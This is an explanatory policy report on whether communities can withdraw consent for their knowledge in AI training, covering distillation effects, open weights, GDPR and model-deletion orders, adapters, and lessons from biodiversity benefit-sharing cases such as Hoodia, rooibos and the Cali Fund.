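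The value may also have spread to other models, because developers often train new models on the answers of older ones, a practice called distillation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the 2025 "Subliminal Learning" experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named cats unusually often when asked for its favourite animal.

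The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained students through an adapter, a small set of numbers added to a model whose original numbers stay fixed, and not when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on giving the student the same background instructions in testing as in training. In one trial, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with matching instructions and in 12.9% with none, against 8.9% before training. Such transfer is also reliable mainly between models built on the same base. On this evidence, a developer need not worry much that a people's values will pass to another model through lists of numbers.

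Ordinary answers are a more serious concern. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a teacher model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in order to reach a goal. Both answered the same science and general-knowledge questions, and the researchers kept only questions that both could answer correctly. They then used the answers to train student models built on different base models. In a separate test, one student avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the other. For another student, the figures were 52% and 28%. The difference remained when a different model reworded the answers, and later training on preference data reduced it but did not eliminate it.

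The effect was much weaker with a second family of teachers, and the researchers had built their teachers to differ sharply on one trait. They also trained the students through adapters, so the finding may not carry over to a developer that retrains all of a model's weights. The amount of data also matters. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of the teacher's trait in the student rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the training examples increased from 10,000 to 60,000. If a developer deletes the river people's principles but trains its next model on a million answers from the old one, the new model will probably still reflect their values.

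### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A developer that runs its model on its own computers and offers it over the internet can switch it off for everyone at once. If it publishes the model's numbers, called open weights, anyone can download them, run them offline, retrain them and share the result. The developer does not know who has copies. It can take down its own download page and change the licence for new users, but it has no technical means of deleting copies that people have already downloaded.

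The First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia (FPCC, 2026) says Meta built speech models for four Indigenous languages in Canada from scraped recordings, apparently against the terms of the organisation that had published the recordings. Meta then released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission. FPCC warns that open licences make the harm worse because anyone can easily reuse the data. Meta could not undo the release even if it agreed that it should have asked.

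Open weights also benefit communities, which can run and adapt the models without depending on a company. But a community that contributes to an open-weight model should understand that its consent is permanent in practice, whatever the contract says.

### What the law can order

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person who has consented to the use of her personal data may withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. She can then demand erasure, unless the company has another legal ground for keeping the data. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. The regulation also allows a company to use some personal data without consent if the use serves the company's "legitimate interests". If the company relied on that ground, she can object to the use, but she has no consent to withdraw.

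The GDPR protects identifiable living people. An elder's voice and life story are her personal data, but the first-fish rule is nobody's personal data, and neither is a story whose only known teller died in 1960. A people has no collective right of erasure. The 60 judges could authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them all, but it would be bringing 60 individual claims. The right can also conflict with collective decisions, since an elder in Europe may withdraw her own testimony even if the council wants it kept. The council cannot use the GDPR to withdraw her testimony against her wishes.

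European regulators have begun to apply the regulation to models as well as files. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised that a trained model may itself contain personal data. It added that an authority could order a developer to erase a model built through unlawful use of personal data.

American regulators have already obtained orders requiring companies to delete trained models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. The agency said the company had misled people about when it used face recognition and had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built with data its app had collected from children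 without their parents' permission.

These cases show that deleting a whole model is a practical remedy, and it avoids the difficulties of unlearning. But they concerned small, specialised systems and companies accused of deceiving people or breaking a statute. A council could use them as a precedent if the developer lied about its plans, though the council would have to persuade the agency to act. The cases would not help if the developer had kept its word and the council had changed its mind. Private lawsuits have not gone as far. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors required it to destroy the pirated book files, but not the models.

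### The Algonquian dictionaries

Communities have sometimes demanded deletion without waiting for a court to order it. The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project, based at Carleton University in Canada, has built online dictionaries with speakers of a family of Indigenous languages for more than 20 years. In March 2023 the project learned that a computer scientist's team wanted the full database of one language for machine translation research. The computer scientist had earlier invited Indigenous organisations and scholars to take part, and they had declined. The project told the students who asked for the data that they needed the language group's permission. The team took the data anyway, copying all the dictionary's example sentences in three languages.

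In October 2023 the team presented its results at a conference and described the work as a collaboration with the Indigenous group. One of the dictionary's Indigenous editors attended. The organisations concerned and the dictionary's four editors then wrote to demand that the team delete the data from all repositories, collections and backups, and stop using the word "collaboration". They based the demand on OCAP, the principles of ownership, control, access and possession that First Nations in Canada apply to their data. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as an example of Indigenous data principles in practice.

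The letter asked the team to delete the data wherever they had put it. Even if the team had fully complied, a translation model already trained on the sentences could have remained. The editors were also able to make the demand only by luck, since they learned of the copying when one of them happened to attend the right conference, much as Carletta Tilousi learned about the Havasupai blood.

The episode also hurt researchers who had behaved well. A group of European linguists had asked for data from the same project and negotiated a restrictive agreement that respected OCAP. After the other team's conduct, the Indigenous group declined to share its data, and the linguists left Algonquian languages out of their study. The project now posts a notice that forbids data mining outright. The notice's first version forbade mining "without permission", but the staff realised they had no time to handle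 requests.

### Finality and the right to leave

Developers have good reasons to want consent that lasts. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and customers build products on it. The river people supplied 0.5% of the developer's judgements. If a contributor of that size could force a full retraining at will, so could 199 others like it, and each could ask for almost the whole cost of retraining in exchange for not withdrawing. A developer facing that risk would probably stop asking communities and go back to scraped material.

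The council's case for a right to withdraw is strongest when the developer can tell it least about future uses, because being able to leave partly makes up for agreeing to uses that nobody can foresee. A permanent agreement would also bind members who are now children. Medical research has settled on a compromise. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health records from half a million volunteers, lets them demand "no further use" but warns them beforehand that it can't remove their data from research already done.

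Contracts can make this compromise more generous to the community. An expiry date ends permission unless the community renews it, so a council too exhausted or divided to act does not stay bound, but a council too busy to answer a letter may lose payments it wanted to keep. If renewal is due at each model version, the community decides when the developer can most easily leave its material out. With three releases a year, that would require three decisions a year, so the council might prefer to renew every second year, with a right to opt out of any version in between.

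Storing the community's files separately is the easiest measure and makes the others possible. The developer gives the files their own label, applies it to every translation, summary and machine-generated text derived from them, and trains on all this material together or at the end of training. The contract should also forbid the developer from publishing the weights or using the model's answers to train models that the agreement does not cover.

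Removable adapters go furthest. The most common kind, called LoRA, changes a table of numbers in the model according to

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

W₀ is the original table, which training leaves unchanged. B and A, which together form the adapter, are two thin tables trained on the new data. Their width is r, and α sets how strongly they affect the model. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a width of 8, the adapter has about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. If only the adapter was trained on the community's material, removing it restores the earlier model exactly. Abdullah X mentions a method called S3T that likewise confines different data to different adapters.

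An adapter can be removed because training it leaves the rest of the model unchanged. But if a community wants its values to affect the model's whole character, and every later model built on it, its contribution has to change the rest of the model too. The contribution becomes harder to withdraw as the developer works it more deeply into the model.

### If the river council withdraws

Suppose the near council's agreement covers the 12 principles and the 25 testimonies still available after both councils' decisions. The 5,000 judgements belong to the 60 people who made them, so the council cannot withdraw them, and each judge needs a way to withdraw her own.

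The developer could put the testimonies and principles into an adapter that it switches on for questions about rivers and fishing. If the council withdrew, the developer would switch the adapter off the same day and delete the files and everything derived from them within, say, 30 days. It could also keep all the river judgements in one of the scoring model's 20 shards. If a judge withdrew, it would retrain that shard without her choices, at a twentieth of the full cost, in time for the next language model. The current language model would keep whatever it had learned from her 83 or so choices, and the developer should have explained this in the form she signed.

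If the council wanted the principles to shape the whole model, an adapter would not work, and the contract would need to set a retirement date for each model. Suppose the developer promises to leave the material out of every model released after the council gives notice, and to withdraw each model 18 months after its release. The last model trained on the principles would then be gone within 18 months of the notice. The council could accept that schedule if it had merely changed its mind, but ask for a faster exit, such as immediate withdrawal of the model, if the developer broke the agreement. Both exits depend on the ban on reusing the model's answers, because a later model trained on those answers could still learn the principles after the council had left.

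## What have consent and benefit-sharing contracts achieved under the biodiversity treaties?

The river council's protections, including its exits, depend on a contract with the developer. Companies and communities have signed similar contracts over plants since the 1990s. Two treaties commit governments to a rule called access and benefit sharing. Under this rule, anyone who wants to use genetic resources, such as plants or microbes, or related traditional knowledge must first get permission and then share what they gain.

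### From request to checkpoint

The Convention on Biological Diversity opened for signature at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992 and took effect in December 1993. Its aims are to conserve biological diversity, use it sustainably and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. It confirmed that states have sovereign rights over these resources, which foreign collectors had often treated as free to take. Article 8(j) requires states to respect and preserve what Indigenous and local communities know about biodiversity, promote wider use of that knowledge with its holders' approval and involvement, and encourage fair sharing of the benefits. These duties are subject to each state's legislation, so they changed little in countries that passed no law.

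In October 2010 governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol, which turned the aim of fair sharing into a procedure. Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to study a Kenyan river plant that local healers use on burns. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources*, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The company applies to the authority that Kenya has designated.
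2. The authority decides in writing whether to give prior informed consent. The healers' community must also agree to the use of its knowledge, as far as Kenyan law provides for this.
3. The company and the providers negotiate mutually agreed terms, the contract that fixes permitted uses and the sharing of benefits. It can also settle who may own patents, whether the company may pass the material on, and what happens if academic research turns commercial.
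4. Kenya issues a permit and publishes it in the Protocol's online register. The permit then serves in every member country as a certificate of compliance. It names the provider, the user and the material, and records whether the use is commercial.
5. France designates checkpoints, such as a research funder or a patent office, where the company must show where the plant came from and on what terms. France must also act against users who broke Kenya's rules.

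Checkpoints were an important innovation, because Kenya can't inspect a laboratory in Lyon.

The Protocol's wording on traditional knowledge is weaker than this sequence suggests. Article 5 requires states to take measures, "as appropriate", so that communities receive a fair share of the benefits when others use their knowledge. Article 7 requires states to aim to ensure that users obtain a community's "prior and informed consent or approval and involvement", which leaves room for something less than consent. Article 12 requires states to take communities' customary laws and protocols into consideration and to inform users of their obligations. Articles 7 and 12 both apply "in accordance with domestic law". User countries must check that companies obtained knowledge properly, but the article that creates checkpoints and certificates mentions only genetic resources.

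A community's position therefore depends heavily on where it lives. South Africa's Biodiversity Act of 2004 goes further than the Protocol by covering even the sale of an unprocessed plant if the trade grew out of traditional knowledge. Costa Rica has drafted rules on Indigenous consent but must first consult peoples in 24 territories and has not found the money to do so.

### The San and Hoodia

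San hunters in southern Africa chewed the stems of Hoodia, a succulent plant, to hold off hunger and thirst. Colonial botanists published this knowledge, which led South Africa's state laboratory, the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), to study the plant. In the mid-1990s CSIR patented the use of the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds without asking the San. In 1998 it licensed the patent to Phytopharm, a British company, which brought in the drug maker Pfizer. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Commercial Development of Hoodia*, a newspaper reported that CSIR had told Phytopharm the San, who number about 100,000, "no longer existed".

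The San learned of the patent because patents are public. Rachel Wynberg, a South African researcher, came across the filing in 1997 and campaigned about it through the non-profit Biowatch. A British newspaper reported the story in 2001, and the embarrassment led CSIR to negotiate.

Many San found the idea of owning life abhorrent, and their leaders could have challenged the patent. But their people were poor, and the leaders chose to negotiate for a share. They asked for 10% of CSIR's royalties, CSIR offered 3%, and in March 2003 the two sides settled on 6%. The San would also get 8% of milestone payments, which a licensee makes when a product passes agreed stages of development. In return, the San gave up any claim to co-own the patent and promised not to contest it or help a competitor.

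The San's 6% share applied only to CSIR's income, not to the companies' profits. The San would have received less than 0.03% of net sales, which implies that CSIR itself would have received less than 0.5%.

The Hoodia project never led to any sales. Pfizer withdrew in 2003, and Unilever, a consumer goods company, took over the next year but abandoned the project in 2008. *Why Unilever canned €20m hoodia project* (Starling, 2011) reported that in Unilever's trial, Hoodia did no better than a placebo at reducing what overweight women ate or weighed over 15 days. The San Council called the trial flawed, partly because the active compound had sunk to the bottom of the liquid, according to NutraIngredients' *Kalahari tribe throws weight at Unilever over hoodia rejection* (2011).

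CSIR had hoped for about $10 million in milestone payments, which would have brought the San $800,000. *Hot air over Hoodia* (Wynberg, 2010) reports that the San's trust had received about $100,000 by October 2010. The San's lawyer gave a lower figure of 500,000 rand, or around $73,000, in *San people's cactus drug dropped by Phytopharm* (2010). Both figures amount to a dollar or less per San person.

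Other peoples, including the Nama, Damara and Topnaar, also knew the plant. CSIR wanted protection against their claims, so the San had to warrant that they were the legal custodians of the knowledge and agree to share their money with anyone who proved otherwise. The San answered that they had lived in the region first and taught the later arrivals. They avoided a similar quarrel among themselves by deciding that heritage is indivisible. They gave 75% of the trust's income in equal parts to San councils in South Africa, Namibia and Botswana, without trying to establish which groups had used Hoodia.

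Meanwhile, dozens of firms sold Hoodia diet pills and drinks, often implying a link with the San. The products often contained little or no Hoodia. The firms owed the San nothing under the CSIR agreement, because the patent covered only the extract. In 2007 South African growers agreed to pay the San 24 rand for each kilogram of dried plant, in a contract that also recognised the Nama and Damara as knowledge holders. But the growers had to declare their own sales, and a year later many were still reluctant to do so.

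### The Kani and Jeevani

The Kani, a tribal people in the hills of Kerala in southern India, negotiated a much larger percentage, though the business was much smaller. In 1987 Kani guides shared the fruit of a wild plant, arogyapacha, with botanists who had noticed that the guides did not tire on long climbs. The Tropical Botanic Garden and Research Institute, which is run by the state, developed a tonic called Jeevani from the plant. In the mid-1990s it licensed the tonic to an Ayurvedic medicine company for seven years, in return for one million rupees and a 2% royalty on sales. The institute promised the Kani half of both, although no Indian law yet required it to.

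The Kani's half of the 2% royalty was 1% of sales, at least 33 times the San's share. But the institute's first payment to the Kani, in 1999, was about 519,000 rupees (roughly $12,000), and royalties made up very little of it, since 500,000 rupees came from their half of the licence fee. The Kani did better than they would have under a contract based on royalties alone, because the fee didn't depend on sales.

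The institute could not pay earlier because the Kani had no body to receive the money. They lived in scattered settlements without a common council and registered a trust only in 1997, about two years after the licence. By then they had begun to quarrel. Support for the deal was strongest around Kuttichal, where the guides came from, while Kani in other areas complained that nobody had consulted them. A group of healers wrote to the state's chief minister to object to the sale of their knowledge to a private company. The Convention on Biological Diversity's case study on Hoodia cites these divisions as a warning to the San. The forest department, which had not signed the contract, could also reduce the Kani's income, and its restrictions on collecting leaves held up production.

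### A levy on rooibos

Rooibos, a plant used to make herbal tea, grows only in and around the Cederberg mountains of South Africa. The San and the Khoi, historically a herding people, used the plant long before settlers traded it. In 2010, the San Council asked the rooibos industry to share its profits, and the two sides signed an agreement in March 2019.

Rooibos companies objected that Khoi and San ancestors had shared the knowledge in the eighteenth century, before the Convention, and that people had sold the tea for about 150 years. They also said that they only traded a plant and did no research on it. *The Rooibos Benefit Sharing Agreement* (Schroeder, Chennells and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the industry eventually accepted that South Africa's law was broader than the treaties and set no time limit. The industry's advertising, which used images of San and Khoi people, didn't help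 its case. A government-sponsored study in 2014 had also found "no evidence to dispute" the San and Khoi claim, according to the University of Cape Town's *San and Khoi claim benefits from rooibos*.

Under the agreement, processors pay a levy of 1.5% of the farm-gate price, which is what they pay farmers for unprocessed leaf. All rooibos passes through a processor, so the levy covers every use, including tea, face cream and flavouring, and nobody has to trace a product back to a particular piece of knowledge. The money goes through the environment ministry in equal parts to a San trust and a Khoi trust. The San and Khoi had agreed on this split in 2012, before they knew how much money there would be. San leaders had studied the failed Maya project in Chiapas and did not want to repeat it.

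The levy raised just over 12.2 million rand from ten processors in its first year, and each trust received 6,138,961.25 rand, according to the South African Government's *Payment of benefits from rooibos to San and Khoi communities a milestone*. These figures imply that the processors bought about 819 million rand's worth of leaf. The San trust's payment for that year was about 12 times what the San's lawyer said Hoodia had brought in over seven years.

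Schroeder and colleagues include two members of the South African San Council, the San's lawyer and a co-chair of the Nagoya Protocol negotiations, so they know the subject well but had reasons to present the result favourably. They admitted that distributing the money would be the harder test. The Khoi trust must share its half with small-scale Cederberg farmers, many of whom descend from the early Khoi. The levy on rooibos leaf does not change who owns the land. Wynberg, Bam Hutchison and Ives (2025) reported in *Indigenous farmers see little gain from rooibos agreement* that, six years after the signing, the farmers still saw minimal benefits and most rooibos land was still white-owned.

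### The 2026 review

In 2026 the Convention's secretariat assessed the Protocol's effectiveness for the second time. By March, 142 countries had joined, up from 105 in early 2018. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), 78% of these countries had some law or policy on access and benefit sharing, but only 46% had designated a checkpoint. The figures come mostly from governments' own reports, and they are better evidence of which rules and offices exist than of how well they work.

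Countries have reported only about $53 million in benefits since the Protocol took effect in 2014, or less than $5 million a year worldwide. More than four-fifths went to India ($34.6 million), Costa Rica ($5.3 million) and South Africa ($4.6 million). The true total is higher, because only 23 countries gave amounts. Many countries have no system for tracking payments, and South Korea keeps its figures secret to protect companies.

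Very little of the money was for traditional knowledge. Ten countries reported any payment for it, and only 3% of certificates cover it. Bhutan, one of the few to give details, received $35,539 for traditional knowledge and passed $29,096 of that directly to the communities. Peru's government said companies found its combined rate of 15% of sales too high, which may have made agreements difficult to reach.

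Non-monetary benefits are more common. Fifty-nine countries reported such benefits for genetic resources, mainly shared research results, joint publications and training, but universities and laboratories received most of them. Communities have sometimes gained more tangible benefits. An Ethiopian agreement on sandalwood created over 130 permanent jobs and paid for electricity that pumps water to one village around the clock.

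The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB), which represents Indigenous peoples and local communities in the treaty talks, responded in August. IIFB's *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026) expressed concern at "moderate progress" on traditional knowledge and called for more training and support. The forum proposed modest amendments and did not ask governments to give up on contracts. For example, where the draft decision urged governments to write step-by-step procedures, the forum asked for the full and effective participation of Indigenous peoples and local communities in writing them.

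### Slower research against stronger bargaining

Many biologists think the rules have done more harm than good. "When the Cure Kills", published in *Science* in 2018 by K. Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues, argued that national laws under the Convention had obstructed the study of biodiversity. Taxonomists, who describe and name species, need to compare specimens from many countries and rarely earn anything from their discoveries. The secretariat's findings support part of this complaint. Researchers regularly report that access rules differ between countries and lack a simple route for non-commercial work. Most of the permits countries reported were for non-commercial purposes, so the paperwork falls mainly on people who have no profits to share.

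Wynberg criticises such deals from the communities' side. Although she helped expose the Hoodia patent, she concluded in 2010 that hopes for these deals were unrealistic and often misleading. Products are costly to develop and usually fail, she argued, and distributing even $100,000 had taken a great deal of the San organisations' energy when their members needed land and basic services more urgently. The 2026 figures are consistent with her doubts about the money.

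Defenders reply that the money is a poor measure, because the rules now require those who use a community's knowledge to ask for its consent. In the 1990s a state laboratory could patent a use of a San plant without speaking to any San. By 2019 the whole rooibos industry was paying the San and Khoi for knowledge it had used for over a century. The Hoodia dispute had helped to put consent, benefit sharing and disclosure of origin into South African law, which gave the San and Khoi their leverage over that industry. Their experience with rooibos then helped them negotiate agreements on two more plants, buchu and honeybush. The San also signed a contract in 2008 on sceletium, a plant that a company now sells as a remedy for anxiety and stress. Under the contract, 5% of sales of the extract goes to a San trust, which shares the money with two communities that had guided the developer. Another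 1% is paid for the use of a San logo.

This reply is convincing for South Africa, but most of the credit belongs to a strong national law and a ministry that paid for the meetings. Communities also needed free legal help. The San's lawyer did most of his rooibos work unpaid, and the Khoi relied on a non-profit's lawyers. Where governments have not provided a law or support, the treaties have given communities little to bargain with. Better bargaining with companies also does not justify delaying taxonomists' work. Under the Protocol, states are already supposed to simplify access for non-commercial research while planning for a later change of purpose, and more of them could do so. The provision on changes of purpose is just as relevant to AI, because commercial developers can train on datasets that academics collected for research.

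### What carries over to AI training

Contracts under the biodiversity treaties work best when whoever wants the knowledge has to ask for it. AI developers have to ask communities for new testimonies, principles or judgements, but they can scrape the web without asking.

| Feature | Under the treaties | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Known provider | A country, and sometimes a community | Carries over for commissioned material, but not for most scraped text |
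| Contract | Mutually agreed terms before use | Carries over, including terms on reuse and changes of purpose |
| Certificate | A permit in a public register | Could carry over as a provenance record attached to the files |
| Checkpoint | An office in the user's country | Could carry over, if a government created one |
| Physical sample | The user needs the plant | Fails: anyone can copy text from anywhere |
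| Number of sources | Usually one plant and a few peoples | Fails: one model draws on millions of sources |
| Patent filing | A public record of what the user did | Fails: a developer can sell a model without filing one |

The river people are a known provider, and their contract could borrow from these cases. The Hoodia and Jeevani cases suggest that the council should ask for a substantial payment at signing, because later income may never arrive. It should also refuse to promise that no other people shares its knowledge. Three other peoples also let the first fish pass, so the council couldn't keep that promise and might have to pay for their claims out of its own share.

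The council should also check what any percentage applies to. Rooibos processors pay 1.5% of the cost of their raw material. If the river people's developer bought its million judgements at 58 pence each, the price the PRISM project paid, they would cost £580,000, and a 1.5% levy would raise £8,700 for all the communities involved. The same rate on the developer's revenue would raise $150 million.

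A checkpoint is easier to imagine for AI than for plants, because only a few companies train the largest models and they announce each release publicly. In the EU, a regulator could ask for evidence of consent along with the training summary that developers must already publish. But the Protocol could not require this, since it covers only knowledge associated with genetic resources. The United States, where many leading developers are based, never ratified even the Convention, so supporters of a similar treaty for AI would have to expect it to stay out of that one too.

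Governments have leverage over companies that need physical samples because they can withhold access to them. CSIR learned about Hoodia from published books, much as a developer learns from scraped pages, and no permit requirement could have stopped it from reading them. But it still had to collect the plant, and Unilever later needed hundreds of hectares of it. A developer that has copied the river people's stories doesn't need to collect anything from the river, so the government has no samples to withhold.

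A developer with millions of sources would need far more contracts than anyone could negotiate. A levy like the one on rooibos would remove the need to trace each use, but somebody would still have to decide who receives the money. Two peoples were able to settle that between themselves for rooibos in 2012, but the communities whose words are in a training set don't know who the others are. Governments faced a similar difficulty with genetic sequences stored as data, and set up a shared fund for them.

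The lack of a patent filing may be the most serious gap for communities that developers have never approached. Wynberg could show what CSIR had done because CSIR had described its invention in a public patent filing. A developer that trains a model on an elder's testimony files no such document, so her people may never learn that they had anything to negotiate about.

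## Does a shared fund work when the source of data cannot be traced?

Contracts under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) and its Nagoya Protocol work only while companies need physical samples, and cheap sequencing has often removed that need. A laboratory can read the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA and store it as text, which negotiators call digital sequence information (DSI). Journals usually require scientists to post this text in an open database when they publish, and anyone can download it without giving a name.

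A botanist with a permit for academic research could sequence the Kenyan river plant that healers use on burns, then post the result online. A cosmetics company in Lyon could then put the relevant genes into yeast and brew the active compound without asking Kenya or the healers for anything, because only the botanist signed a contract. In 2019 Edward Hammond described a similar real case in a briefing for Third World Network. Regeneron, an American drug company, had developed an Ebola treatment with the help of a gene sequence from a virus that infected a patient in Guinea. A German institute had posted the sequence online, so Regeneron did not have to negotiate for the sample.

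### Why governments gave up on tracing

In December 2022, at a summit in Montreal, governments agreed for good technical reasons that tracing every genetic sequence was impractical, and decided to set up a shared fund. A company designing one enzyme may compare thousands of related genes from many countries and keep a little of what it learns from each. A gene may come from a plant that grows in six countries, and many older database records don't list a country. Scientists also feared that permits would slow urgent work. When Chinese researchers posted the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, vaccine designers elsewhere started work within days.

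Richer countries, where most of the companies are, also preferred not to trace sequences. Down To Earth's *Intense lobbying on about how and when benefits from digital sequence information* reported that a group including Japan, the United States, Canada and Australia opposed any tracking system. African and Latin American governments and India wanted users to have legally binding duties. The African governments also proposed a database under the Convention that would release sequences only to users who accepted its stated terms. This would create the contract that open databases lack.

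According to critics in Mongabay India's *Dissonance over DSI dominates biodiversity COP* (2024), no existing database is accountable to the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, and most of the large ones belong to the European Union, Japan and the United States, though only the United States never joined the Convention. A new database could not have recalled sequences already copied around the world. It might have worked for new sequences, but Norway, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and Australia opposed it.

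The argument continued in 2026, when a study for the CBD examined options including a full database, compulsory registration at existing databases, and AI tools that would look for signs of use by scientists and companies. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *CBD* for Third World Network that many developing countries wanted other experts to review the study. He called it flawed and pointed to potential conflicts of interest.

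### Who should pay, and how much

Governments settled the fund's rules in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. They are in decision 16/2, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024). A company should pay if it belongs to a sector that benefits from sequence data, uses such data directly or indirectly, and exceeds at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years:

- total assets of $20 million;
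- sales of $50 million;
- profit of $5 million.

The rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, which are equal when profit is a tenth of revenue. A drug company with revenue of $50 billion and profit of $10 billion would pay $100 million based on profit or $50 million based on revenue. A company making a loss would owe nothing under the profit measure. The decision does not specify who chooses the measure.

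The sectors are drugs, food supplements, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and technical services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence". Public databases, universities and public research institutions do not have to pay. A company that pays gets a certificate for the year and is not expected to pay more for data that the fund covers.

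At least half of the money should support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify, "where appropriate" and subject to national law. It can reach them through governments or institutions that the communities choose. The provisions use "should" throughout, the rates are only indicative, and governments invited one another to encourage payment through laws or incentives.

### Seven thousand dollars

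The Cali Fund opened in February 2025 and had received $1,000 by the end of the year. Its designers had mentioned raising a billion dollars a year. If companies contributed 0.1% of their revenue, that would require contributors with a combined annual revenue of a trillion dollars.

By October 2026 the UN biodiversity fund had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British companies Prozomix and TierraViva AI had given $5,000 and $1,000, and the Belgian company E-BIOM had given $1,085. Two more companies had pledged $3,571. A company exactly at the sales and profit thresholds would owe $50,000 a year, about seven times what the fund had collected in 20 months.

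Companies worry about paying twice. Decision 16/2 lets countries keep their own rules on sequence data but invites them to align those rules with the fund. Brazil's 2015 biodiversity law covers genetic information as well as samples and generally charges 1% of net revenue from a product. A company could pay the fund, receive its certificate and still owe money in Brazil. Companies therefore want national governments to recognise the certificates. Governments that support the fund have called for national rules that avoid duplicate claims, in a statement published by Germany's environment ministry.

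Another complaint is that the rate applies to all of a company's revenue. Human genes fall outside the Convention, so a drug company whose products mainly target human proteins can fairly argue that much of its income depends little on the world's plants and microbes. Guilherme Cintra of IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation, said the fund relies on "inaccurate assumptions" about how companies use data to discover medicines and overlaps with existing law. But if the rate applied only to particular products, somebody would have to show which products depended on which sequences, which is the problem the fund was supposed to avoid.

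A company that pays also gets no data that its non-paying competitors lack, because sequences remain free to everyone. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. According to Pakhi Das of the non-profit Plant-for-the-Planet, no country had a law to encourage contributions or was discussing one.

The drug industry wanted more than better certificates. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026), published as the October summit opened, cites documents in which IFPMA called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. Cintra denies that low participation reflects a lack of commitment to biodiversity, and an industry may lobby in good faith against a badly designed charge. But a company that rejects the fund's rationale is unlikely to start paying just because the paperwork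 improves.

Critics expected trouble from the start. Within weeks of the Cali summit, Ramakrishnan (2024) asked in *COP16* whether the fund would receive any money. That month, Catalina Gonda accused rich countries of promoting private finance for nature while blocking compulsory payments from companies that profit from genetic data (Scoop, *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed*).

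Shared funds can collect money when the payers need something in return. Under a 2011 World Health Organization (WHO) framework, manufacturers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests together contribute about $28 million a year towards WHO's flu laboratories. The manufacturers are a fairly small group that WHO can identify, and they depend on its laboratories for the viruses and data that keep vaccines up to date. In newer talks on sharing other dangerous pathogens, developing countries have said that contracts and identifying users are indispensable, according to Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on Biodiversity and Traditional Knowledge* (2026).

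### The decision in Yerevan

In Cali, governments promised to set the thresholds, the rates and a formula for distributing the money at their next summit, in Yerevan, Armenia. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reported that the summit ended on 31 October 2026 with agreement on all the major texts. The Armenian president had submitted a draft decision on sequence data with the same title as the 2024 decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. The final wording may differ from the draft in places.

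The draft kept the rates at 1% and 0.1%, still as indicative figures. It created a working group, subject to funding, to report to the next summit, in Quito in 2028. It also invited views on what "direct and indirect use" means and on whether companies should pay according to their products and services. In the meantime, the fund could issue transitional certificates while governments told the Convention's secretariat what it would take to give the certificates legal effect. Varshney (2026), in *CBD COP17*, judged that the whole summit had ended with "little more than postponed decisions", which is a fair description of this draft.

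Developing countries had other objections, and in August more than 70 of them asked for a review of the agreements between UN bodies that govern the fund, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *CBD*. At the close of the summit, the CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, warned against a system that commercialises genetic resources from poorer countries without accountability, consent or fair sharing (Forest & Finance, *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17*, 2026).

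### Where the money would go

Under the president's draft, the fund's steering committee could distribute money before the 2028 summit adopts a formula, but only if the fund reached $150 million. At the pace of its first 20 months, that would take about 35,000 years. The interim formula is nevertheless worth working through, because any fund that doesn't trace its sources needs some other way to choose recipients. With exactly $150 million, it would divide the money like this:

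| Recipients | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries and economies in transition | Equal shares | $15 million |
| The same countries | More for those with lower income per person | $7.5 million |
| The same countries | An index of each country's biodiversity | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | The same three criteria | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | A reserved share | $7.5 million |

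The weights greatly affect how much each country receives. Suppose 140 countries share the first half of the money, including a large forested country with 8% of the total biodiversity index score and a small island state with 0.1%. Leaving aside the part that depends on income, the forested country would get about $4.3 million and the island about $160,000. If governments swapped the weights, so that 70% went in equal shares and 20% by biodiversity, the forested country would get about $1.6 million and the island about $390,000. A heavier equal share favours regions with many small countries, such as the Pacific, over those with a few very large and biodiverse ones. Makowska and Curran (2026), in a working paper for the London School of Economics, model such shifts between regions and the fund's likely revenue.

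The formula does not depend on where sequences came from. Decision 16/2 had listed geographical origin as a possible criterion, while noting that the records are often incomplete or unrepresentative. Without that criterion, the healers' community in Kenya would receive the same amount whether companies used its plant in a hundred products or in none. The fund would work more like a conservation tax than payment for a contribution. That may be a sensible use of the money, and it spares communities quarrels over who knew a plant first. But a community that wants recognition for its contribution would not get it from the fund.

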